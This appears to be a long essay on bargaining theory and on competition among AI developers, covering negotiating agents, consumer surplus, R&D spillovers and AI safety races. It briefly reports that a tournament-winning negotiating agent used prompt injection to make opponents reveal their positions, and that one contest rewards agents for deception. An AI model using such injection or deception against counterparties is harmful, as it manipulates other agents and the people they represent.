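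The historical evidence on whether trade prevents war is also mixed. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914, although many observers had thought their trade made war unthinkable. Skaperdas and Syropoulos contrast this with Western Europe after 1945, where the members of the European Community gradually built common institutions for managing their disputes as they opened their markets. They think that trade can help resolve a conflict but can't secure peace by itself. Because the institutions developed alongside trade, we can't tell from the European case how much of the peace was due to trade.

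### When there is far more to share

In the fixed-prize model, a larger prize doesn't make peace more likely, because arming rises in proportion to it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more hopeful about very large gains. In a 2018 talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he imagined that new technologies gave humanity a thousand times its present resources. Fighting over them might seem silly, because cooperation would be a safer way to become much better off. In an essay with the same title, Drexler (2024) argues that such prospects can reduce greed and conflict even if dividing the resources is a zero-sum game.

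Whether this is right depends on how much the rivals value a second share. Suppose each can either accept an equal share for certain or fight for both shares and risk getting nothing. The table shows how likely victory must be for fighting to be worthwhile.

| Value of x units to a rival | When each share is 1 | When each share is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 50% |
| √x | 71% | 71% |
| ln(1 + x) | 63% | 91% |

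In the first row, the second share is worth as much as the first, as the contest models assume, and the size of the shares makes no difference. In the last row, the value is the natural logarithm of 1 + x, which rises ever more slowly. The first 1,000 units are worth 6.9 and the next 1,000 add only 0.7. For rivals who value resources this way, few gambles justify risking the first share, and Drexler's conclusion follows.

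A larger surplus makes fighting less attractive only if the rivals come close to having all they want. Disliking risk isn't enough, as the middle row shows. Someone who values resources by their square root is more cautious than someone who cares only about the average, but is equally cautious at any scale.

Even then, the rivals may not disarm. If arms determine each side's share in a settlement, a rival who values income by its logarithm arms as much as one who cares only about the average, because the choice that maximizes his income also maximizes its logarithm. With 2,000 units to divide and m at 1, each side would still spend 500 on arms.

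The result is different if arming uses up something that wealth can't easily replace, such as lives or years of work. Suppose this loss is proportional to arming and is subtracted directly from the logarithmic value each rival gets from its own share. Raising the prize from 2 to 2,000 then only about doubles arming.

Rivals may also want things that greater wealth doesn't supply. If each wants to rule the other, only one can succeed, however rich they both become. And if most of the gains lie in the future, a side that expects to become weaker will settle only if it believes it will still receive its share. If it doesn't, larger future gains give it more reason to fight while it can still win.

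## Creating and claiming value in one negotiation

Rivals who settle before a war save what the fighting would have destroyed. Parties who aren't considering a fight can also gain from an agreement, and how much they gain depends on its terms. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie distinguished two kinds of bargaining in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), their study of unions and employers. In *distributive bargaining*, one side's gain is the other's loss, as when a buyer and a seller haggle only over price. In *integrative bargaining*, the parties look for terms that make both better off. Most negotiations involve both, because the parties still have to divide whatever they gain.

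### Trading one issue for another

Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a field and a forest, and neither can use any of the land until they agree on how to divide it. Ann keeps sheep, so the field is worth 80 to her and the forest 20. Ben sells timber, so the field is worth 20 to him and the forest 80. If they split both the field and the forest in half, each gets 40 plus 10, or 50. If Ann takes the whole field and Ben the whole forest, each gets 80, and the total value of the same land rises from 100 to 160.

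The gain comes entirely from the difference between them. If both kept sheep, every division would be worth 100 in total, and they could only argue about shares.

The even split is tempting because it looks fair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes tests for AI negotiators, including a task of this kind in which splitting each issue equally yields 300 points and trading yields 400. The task is meant to identify programs that settle for the even split.

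### Why negotiators hide what they want

Ann and Ben can find the trade only if at least one of them reveals which piece of land matters more. In *The Manager as Negotiator*, Lax and Sebenius (1986) pointed out that the moves that create value, such as being open about one's priorities, also make it easier for the other side to claim that value.

Suppose Ben says truthfully that he wants the forest most. Ann replies that she does too, and that she values it at 80 and the field at 20. They agree to look for a division that gives each of them 50. Ann then appears to give way by offering to take the field if she also gets 37.5% of the forest. By her stated values, this is worth 20 + 30 = 50 to her, and Ben's 62.5% of the forest is worth 50 to him. But Ann's share is really worth 80 + 7.5 = 87.5 to her.

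| | Ann gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are open, and they trade | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Ann hides her priorities, Ben is open | 87.5 | 50 | 137.5 |
| Both hide their priorities, and they split each piece | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ann gains 7.5 by lying, and Ben loses 30. Only 7.5 of his loss goes to her. Neither of them gets the other 22.5, because Ann now owns trees she has little use for.

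In this table, neither of them does worse by hiding. If Ben is open, Ann gets 87.5 by hiding instead of 80, and if Ben hides, she gets 50 either way. The same is true for Ben. But if both follow this reasoning and hide, each gets 50 when they could have had 80 by being open. Lax and Sebenius called this the *negotiator's dilemma*.

If both lie, the result could be even worse. If Ann claims to want the forest most, Ben claims to want the field most, and each believes the other, the obvious trade gives each of them the land they want less, which is worth 20 to them.

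Ann's lie works only if Ben can't check it, and he might be able to check by looking at her sheep. Negotiators can also reveal their priorities a little at a time and stop if the other side doesn't reciprocate. The dilemma is most severe between strangers who will deal with each other only once.

### The fixed-pie assumption

Negotiators can also miss a good trade even when nobody hides anything, because they don't expect one to exist. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) defines the *fixed-pie error* as assuming that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own when they are not. Ann would make this error if she assumed that Ben wanted the field as much as she did.

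Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie studied the error in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990) by comparing what negotiators believed about the other party's interests with what those interests were. They collected numerical estimates, ratings, and spontaneous comments the negotiators made while thinking aloud. All three showed that people entered the negotiation wrongly assuming a fixed sum. Many corrected themselves as they talked, and those who saw the potential for joint gain did better than those who missed or underestimated it.

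In *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990), negotiators who learned about the other party's interests early also earned more than those who learned late. After five minutes, the comments of the more accurate negotiators already differed from those of the others in six ways. Early learning may not have caused the higher earnings, since a skilled negotiator might both learn faster and bargain better.

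Many people also failed to notice when both sides wanted the same thing. For instance, Ann and Ben might both want to divide the land in spring. If each assumes the other prefers autumn, they may compromise on summer, which suits neither. Thompson and Hastie found that this *incompatibility error* was unrelated to the fixed-pie error, so a person who avoids one may still make the other.

### What private information makes impossible

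Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in one important case no procedure can completely solve the problem by making it safe to be honest.

In their model, a seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The two write down prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object.

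If both were honest, they would trade whenever the buyer valued the object more. But the seller can get a better price by asking for more than his value, and the buyer by offering less than hers. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, the seller asks for two thirds of his value plus 25, and the buyer offers two thirds of hers plus 8.3. If the object is worth 40 to him and 60 to her, he asks for 51.7 and she offers 48.3, so they don't trade and miss out on a joint gain of 20.

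The buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. As a result, 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the sales with the least to gain, so the pair still get 84% of the total possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules would do better on average in this example.

Under their general theorem, no procedure can guarantee that a sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The theorem applies if the two values are independent and could fall anywhere within overlapping ranges, and each party knows only their own. Either party must also be free to refuse to take part, and nobody can subsidise the trade.

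A subsidy is needed because, for both sides to be honest, the buyer has to pay less than the seller receives. The buyer has no reason to understate her value if she pays only what the object is worth to the seller, and the seller has no reason to overstate his if he receives what it is worth to her. If the object is worth 40 to him and 60 to her, she would pay 40 and he would receive 60, so somebody else would have to supply the other 20. In the example with values between 0 and 100, the subsidy would have to average at least 16.7, which is the whole average gain from trade.

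The theorem does not imply that bargaining usually fails or that the losses are large. If the buyer's lowest possible value for the object is above the seller's highest, a fixed price between the two always leads to a sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the ranges overlap but only a few values are possible. The object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale.

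Fixed prices can do fairly well because nobody can improve the price by lying. In the example with values from 0 to 100, a price of 50 captures 75% of the possible gain. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, the two lose at most half of the possible gain to private information.

Other results depend on changing the model. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) found that fully efficient trade can be possible if the value people place on the object depends on how much money they have. It also lists papers showing that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

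The theorem also assumes that both parties lie whenever lying benefits them. Two honest people who traded at the midpoint would complete every worthwhile sale. The theorem concerns a single object, so it doesn't cover a negotiation like Ann and Ben's. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the model to two people negotiating over two assets.

### A tournament of negotiating agents

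Companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Many newer agents run on large language models, which can read and write ordinary language. Users instruct these agents with a written *prompt*.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other, for a total of more than 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, the agents negotiated the sale of a chair, and only the price mattered. In two others, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a job candidate, the agents could gain by trading across issues.

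Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). The table shows the estimated difference between prompts scoring 0 and 100 in the scenarios with several issues. A completed deal created about 4,300 points of value.

| | Value created, all negotiations | Agent's own points, all negotiations | Value created, deals only | Agent's own points, deals only |
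|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +547 | +259 | no clear effect | −61 |
| Dominance | no clear effect | no clear effect | −11 | +41 |

Warm agents created more value because they reached more deals. About 31% of these negotiations ended without a deal. When agents did reach a deal, warmth made no measurable difference to its total value, and the warmer agent got less. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made, and total value fell by only about 0.25%.

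People chose what to write in their prompts, so something else about the warm prompts may explain their success. Warmth and dominance together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the results.

The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, slipping text into a message that the other agent treats as an instruction. This made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept the offer. The other agents' ratings of their dealings with it were among the worst 4% in the competition.

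The best all-round agent instead prepared before it negotiated. Its prompt included instructions to work through its own goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and safeguards to keep opponents from seeing this analysis. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. So a negotiator can be good at both, at least if it can reason in private.

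Some developers deliberately train agents to deceive. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a contest for negotiating programs, rewards agents both for the deal they get and for how well they deceive the opponent.

### Agreements that leave value unclaimed

Agents can agree often and still settle on poor terms. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached an agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns on average. But in more than 99% of these agreements, at least one side could have gained without hurting the other, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value.

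The agents did especially badly on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing. They found the ideal term no more often than the study's baseline rate of about a quarter of the time. Thompson and Hastie saw the same error in people, but here rivalry or bad temper could not have caused it.

Agents did better on a different kind of task in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), where several of the contracts they negotiated were at or close to the best possible when the setting involved no randomness. How much value agents leave behind therefore seems to depend on what they are negotiating about.

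### Do stronger agents enlarge the total?

All the agents in the competition used GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions, not models. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models in scenarios from business school courses and measured the total value of each deal separately from each side's share.

To see how much value a model could create, the researchers had it negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself. For comparison, 23 pairs of business students averaged 87.4% of the maximum total. The "added tools" in the table are one module that tracks the other side's preferences and another that plans.

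| Model on both sides | Share of the maximum total | With added tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Better negotiators can therefore enlarge the total when they face each other, but a model that is strong in general isn't always a good negotiator. Opus 4.5, one of the leading models of 2025, did significantly worse than the students until it had the added tools. GPT-5 gained little from the tools because it was already close to the maximum total, and once negotiators reach that maximum, more skill can only change how they divide it.

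The most realistic evidence on negotiations between stronger and weaker agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. Each person told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices, and the agents negotiated without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, who exchanged goods based on only one of the runs. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

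In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Most presumably created a surplus by moving things from people who no longer wanted them to people who did. In one exception, an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Opus got its users better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they are transfers between buyer and seller.

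In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus may have found worthwhile trades that would otherwise not have happened, or it may have reached available trades before Haiku did. If Opus created many new trades, the real run, where everybody had it, should have had more deals than the others. But it had slightly less than a quarter of the 782 deals made across all four runs. A single run is weak evidence, and the number of deals doesn't measure how much they were worth to people.

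The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with Opus did. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and strangers or companies might bargain harder.

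Stronger agents have so far enlarged the total mainly when they negotiated with each other and there was still value to find. Against weaker agents, their clearest effect is that they take more. People therefore have a reason to pay for a stronger agent even if it creates nothing, much as a lord has a reason to hire soldiers. Anthropic estimates that if a buyer and a seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the price of an item would change by only 23 cents.

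## What competition among AI developers creates and what it only moves

When an AI developer releases a better model, some of its new customers use it for things no AI could do before, while others have just switched from a rival. Economists call it *business stealing* when a firm gains only the customers or profit that a rival loses. Research can also produce *spillovers*, benefits to others who did not pay for the work, as when engineers at one company copy a method another company has published.

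Here is an example with invented numbers, in which developer A spends 60 on research and releases an improved model:

| Effect | A | B | Users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers switch from B to A | +70 | −70 | 0 | 0 |
| People find new uses for A's model | +30 | 0 | +60 | +90 |
| B copies A's method | 0 | +5 | +20 | +25 |
| A's research | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Net result | +40 | −65 | +80 | +55 |

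The first row is a transfer, but the other rows depend on it. Without the customers it takes from B, A would lose 30 on the research and wouldn't do it, even though A, B and the users together gain 55 from it. Business stealing can therefore pay for work that benefits everyone else.

It can also lead to work that benefits nobody. Suppose B spends 60 on the same research instead of copying A's method, and finishes shortly after A. The total falls from 55 to −5 because B has paid for something it could have learned for free.

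### Too many labs or too few

Duplicated research isn't always wasted, because the first lab to try may fail. Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) studied such duplication with models of patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the whole reward.

In a simple version, each lab that enters pays 10 and has a 50% chance of making a discovery worth 100 to society. If several labs succeed, one of them gets the reward at random. The first lab adds 50 to the expected value of the research, the second adds 25 and the third adds 12.5. A fourth would add only 6.25, less than its entry cost of 10, so society does best with three labs.

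But if the winner keeps the full 100, a fourth lab can expect to earn about 23. Only 6.25 of this is new value, and the rest comes out of the other three labs' expected earnings. Labs keep entering until there are nine, and together they use up almost everything the discovery is worth. If the winner keeps only a small part of the value, too few labs enter.

| Share of the value that the winner keeps | Labs that enter | Chance of a discovery | Society's net gain |
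|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 99.8% | 9.8 |
| 40% | 3 | 87.5% | 57.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 50% | 40 |

In Loury's model, extra research makes a discovery come sooner instead of making it more likely. He found that when the reward equals the discovery's full value, each firm invests more than is best for society and too many firms enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz likewise found that competing firms can do too much duplicate research. So whether there are too many AI labs or too few depends partly on how much the labs can keep of the value they create.

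### How much innovators keep

Innovators have usually kept very little of the surplus they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, which summarizes work by the economist William Nordhaus, reports his estimate that they captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation in American business after the Second World War. Their share started at about 7% and shrank over time.

Nordhaus compared this with the dot-com boom. If the entrepreneurs of the late 1990s could have kept 90% of the surplus from their innovations, their companies would have gained about $6 trillion in value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. He doubted that they could, given the historical figure. Investors who expect AI companies to keep most of the surplus from AI are making a similar bet, though they could still be right about a company whose rivals never catch up.

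Spillovers and business stealing are hard to separate because a firm's research can help and hurt the same rival. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring how similar American firms' technologies were and how much their markets overlapped. Firms with similar technologies can learn from each other, and firms that sell similar products can take each other's customers, but either can happen without the other.

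Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated the effects of research using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which led some firms to do more research for reasons unrelated to their prospects. They found that spillovers outweighed business stealing, and that the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that did the research. Their 2007 working paper also found spillovers in three high-tech sectors that it examined separately.

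Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to 4. At a ratio of 4, research that earns a firm an extra 10% a year earns society about 40%.

These results suggest that, on average, research by rival companies does far more than shift customers among them. But the data end before generative AI. The leading AI developers use very similar technology and sell very similar products, so both spillovers and business stealing among them are probably strong. When developers keep their methods secret, they weaken the spillovers but not the business stealing. The estimates also leave out any accidents the research might cause.

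### What users gain

*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated the average value per user from the share who refused each offer, then multiplied it by the number of adult users.

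| Date | Average value per user per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |

The 2024 figures come from slides by Collis. The average value is the same in the first two rows, so the increase between them comes entirely from more users. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the surplus reached $183 billion in July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

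A small share of users accounts for much of the $172 billion total. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less. The blogger stevenc81 points out in *What AI is actually worth* that using this median instead of the average would reduce the total to $16 billion. After several corrections, he estimates the total at about $25 billion, with a plausible range of $5 billion to $60 billion.

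Multiplying the median by the number of people can give the wrong total. If ten people value something at $1 each and an eleventh values it at $1,000, the group would lose $1,010 without it, but the median would put the loss at $11. The criticism is still fair if the highest answers are unreliable, which they may be because nobody in the survey had to give anything up. About half of the respondents also use AI for work, so some of the value may belong to their employers. However, 12% refused even $500, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no value above that amount, which lowers their estimate. Users clearly gain, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

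The survey also compares having AI tools with going a month without any, so it measures what the technology is worth, not what competition between developers adds. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude didn't differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and those who used several tools didn't value it significantly more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this may mean that the average user can easily replace one tool with another. If so, users gain little from switching, no matter how much developers spend to win them.

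Users' share of the total gain is harder to estimate. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an op-ed in which Collis and Brynjolfsson compared the $97 billion in consumer surplus for 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue for four large developers. If that revenue is counted as the developers' gain, users received about 93% of the total. But revenue isn't profit, and developers may have lost money while users gained.

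Revenue has also grown quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue alone at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026 and attributes the company's growth to coding and other work by agents. The current split also depends on what business customers gain, which the consumer surveys don't measure.

### Lower prices

Competition can benefit users by lowering prices, and only part of this benefit is a transfer from sellers. Suppose 100 people pay 10 each for a service that costs 2 per person to provide. A rival enters and the price falls to 4. The existing users gain 600, which the sellers lose. If another 50 people start using the service and value it at 7 on average, their use creates a new surplus of 250.

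The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the prices of models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The price per million tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word) fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

Lower token prices don't always reduce people's AI bills, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model costs a tenth as much per token but uses 20 times as many tokens, each task costs twice as much. Users can now get 2022-quality answers for very little, but may pay more than before for the best answer available. Test scores can also exaggerate how much the price of a given quality has fallen, since a cheap model may match an older one on a test but fail more often at real work.

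Competition accounts for only some of the decline in prices. Better chips and more efficient models would have lowered costs even for a monopolist, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

### More code, few more releases

Some customers use AI to produce things for other people, so another question is how much more they produce with it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

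With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the last figure leaves out the most autonomous agents because they can't release software directly.

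Demirer and colleagues say the difference arises because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can replace much of the other. If software output depends equally on code and human review, with this elasticity, then doubling the code with the same amount of review raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

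Many new apps also attract few users. The number of new apps grew in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any of them. If additional apps only compete for the same users, each one's success is mostly business stealing. But users may need longer to discover good new apps, and we can't tell from the data whether slow discovery or low quality explains the result. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be adding more.

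The book market shows a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

### How long a lead lasts

In the contest models, rivals spend more when a small lead in arming makes a large difference to who wins. Epoch AI, a research institute, has data on how long leads in AI last. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models led between then and June 2026, each for a median of about seven weeks.

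Companies stay ahead longer than models do. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, which kept the company ahead for 194 days in a row. Some changes in the lead are too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

Developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind either. Epoch AI found that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. Open models used to lag further behind, taking more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

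The gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* suggests that it is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, as on public ones. On a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But Cloutier and colleagues judge that the best open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue.

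Such small gaps limit how long a developer can charge high prices for a given capability, because any company with suitable computers can run an open model and sell access to it. They are also a sign that knowledge spreads, though open developers also do plenty of their own research.

The contest may still be highly decisive. In the guns-and-butter model, two equal lords have even odds however high the decisiveness m is. AI developers may likewise be close together because none of them dares to spend less. To estimate m, one would need to know how much a developer's position changes when it outspends its rivals. The data on leads show only that no victory so far has ended the contest.

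### Could a lead become permanent?

One argument that a future lead could be different is that the first developer to automate its AI research could use better AI to build still better AI, and competitors might be unable to catch up.

Suppose developer A automates its research four months before developer B and then works ten times as fast. By the time B automates too, A has made 40 months' worth of ordinary progress and B only four, so A's lead has grown from four months' worth of progress to 40. But if B now also works ten times as fast, it will reach A's present level in four months, which means it is no further behind in calendar time than before.

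Automation therefore doesn't make the lead permanent by itself. A would have to use its temporary lead to do something that B can't undo, such as buying up the supply of advanced chips or sabotaging B's systems. Whether it could do this in four months depends on how much of an advantage those 40 months of progress give it, but at that speed even a lead that looks short today might be long enough.

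Bottlenecks may prevent such a speed-up. If AI research depends on experiments and human judgement as software depends on review, automating one part will speed up the whole much less than tenfold. But the estimates from GitHub cover only the tools of 2022 to 2026, and Demirer and colleagues expect the effect to depend on whether future models can take over more of the later steps. If AI did every step, no human bottleneck would remain, though computers would still need time to run the experiments.

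*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the Capabilities Index, notes that the method could detect a rapid acceleration of this kind. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The steady rate is evidence that runaway acceleration in research hasn't begun, but it doesn't rule out its starting later.

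Developers may spend much more to win a lead if they believe it has even a small chance of being permanent. Suppose two developers compete for a lead worth 16, and m is 1. By the formula for a fixed prize, each spends a quarter of the prize, or 4. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the lead will be permanent and worth 2,000. The prize is then worth about 214 on average, and each developer spends about 54, even though there is a 90% chance that the lead will be brief.

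### Which spending resembles arming

Unlike soldiers in the contest models, who leave nothing behind, a data centre can still be used if its owner loses the contest. Another company can rent the computers, and the buildings and power lines may be useful for decades. Computers that answer users' questions also produce something, so spending on them is arming only if they stand idle.

Money that developers pay for scarce resources is partly a transfer. If two companies bid up a researcher's salary from 1 million to 10 million, the extra 9 million goes to the researcher. Society loses only if the researcher would have done more valuable work elsewhere. The same is true when developers bid up the price of chips, except that a higher price also gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

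Among AI developers, the closest thing to arming is spending to release a model slightly before a rival. Suppose a new model adds 100 a month to the total surplus, of which users get 80 and its developer 20. The first developer to release such a model also takes 300 a month in profit from its rival until the rival catches up. A two-month head start is then worth 640 to that developer but only 200 to users and both developers combined.

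If finishing two months earlier costs 400, the developer will pay, and the total falls by 200. If both developers pay, neither gets ahead. They spend 800 between them, and users get the better models two months sooner, which is worth 200. Spillovers could outweigh the loss if other people learn enough from the rushed work, but they would probably have learned much the same two months later.

Chips are an intermediate case. They can serve users after a training run is over, but newer chips soon do the same work with less electricity. Company accounts don't separate spending on computers that only brings a release forward from the rest. One could roughly estimate that share by asking what each developer would still buy if all of them agreed to slow down. They would still need enough computers to serve their users, but they could train each new model over more months with fewer chips.

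### Racing at the expense of safety

People who neither build nor buy AI can also gain or lose from the competition. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, can find software flaws by itself, and Anthropic's partners used it to repair their systems before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anyone who relies on the repaired software benefits without paying Anthropic. But attackers may soon have similar models, which would put anyone still using unrepaired software at greater risk.

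A larger worry is that developers will neglect safety to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

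A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In equilibrium, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

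1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ.
2. If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en)

The teams choose complete safety if μ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, is at least the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

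Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

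More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. For example, if e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

More information is dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners on safety would benefit them. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Real developers publish their test scores, and the best AI systems are nearly tied, which is the worst situation in this model. But nobody knows the real value of μ, so we can't tell from the table how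 dangerous the real race is.

In the model, teams race even though a disaster is the worst possible outcome for them. Real developers, like Olson's narrow interest groups, may bear only a small part of the damage they cause, while outsiders bear the rest. Such developers have even less reason to hold back than the teams in the model.

### Is it really such a race?

EA Forum's *AI race* lists two conditions for the model to apply, both open to question: the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits, and each team can go faster by relaxing its precautions.

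So far, the lead has passed between developers many times without anyone taking most of the benefits. Developers who keep competing can respond to each other's conduct, which gives them a reason for restraint, much as the two lords could keep the peace if they expected to meet again. That restraint could disappear if developers came to believe the next lead would be permanent.

Safety can also help a developer win. Customers don't want a model that deletes their files, and Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that markets, liability law and regulation all give companies some reason to be careful. If having a safer product makes up half the ground a team loses by taking precautions, the formula becomes s = 2μ/(en), and the risk in the example with five teams that know nothing about capabilities falls from 60% to 20%.

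This works best for failures that customers notice. A developer loses business if its model gives bad legal advice, but customers have less reason to pay for precautions against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

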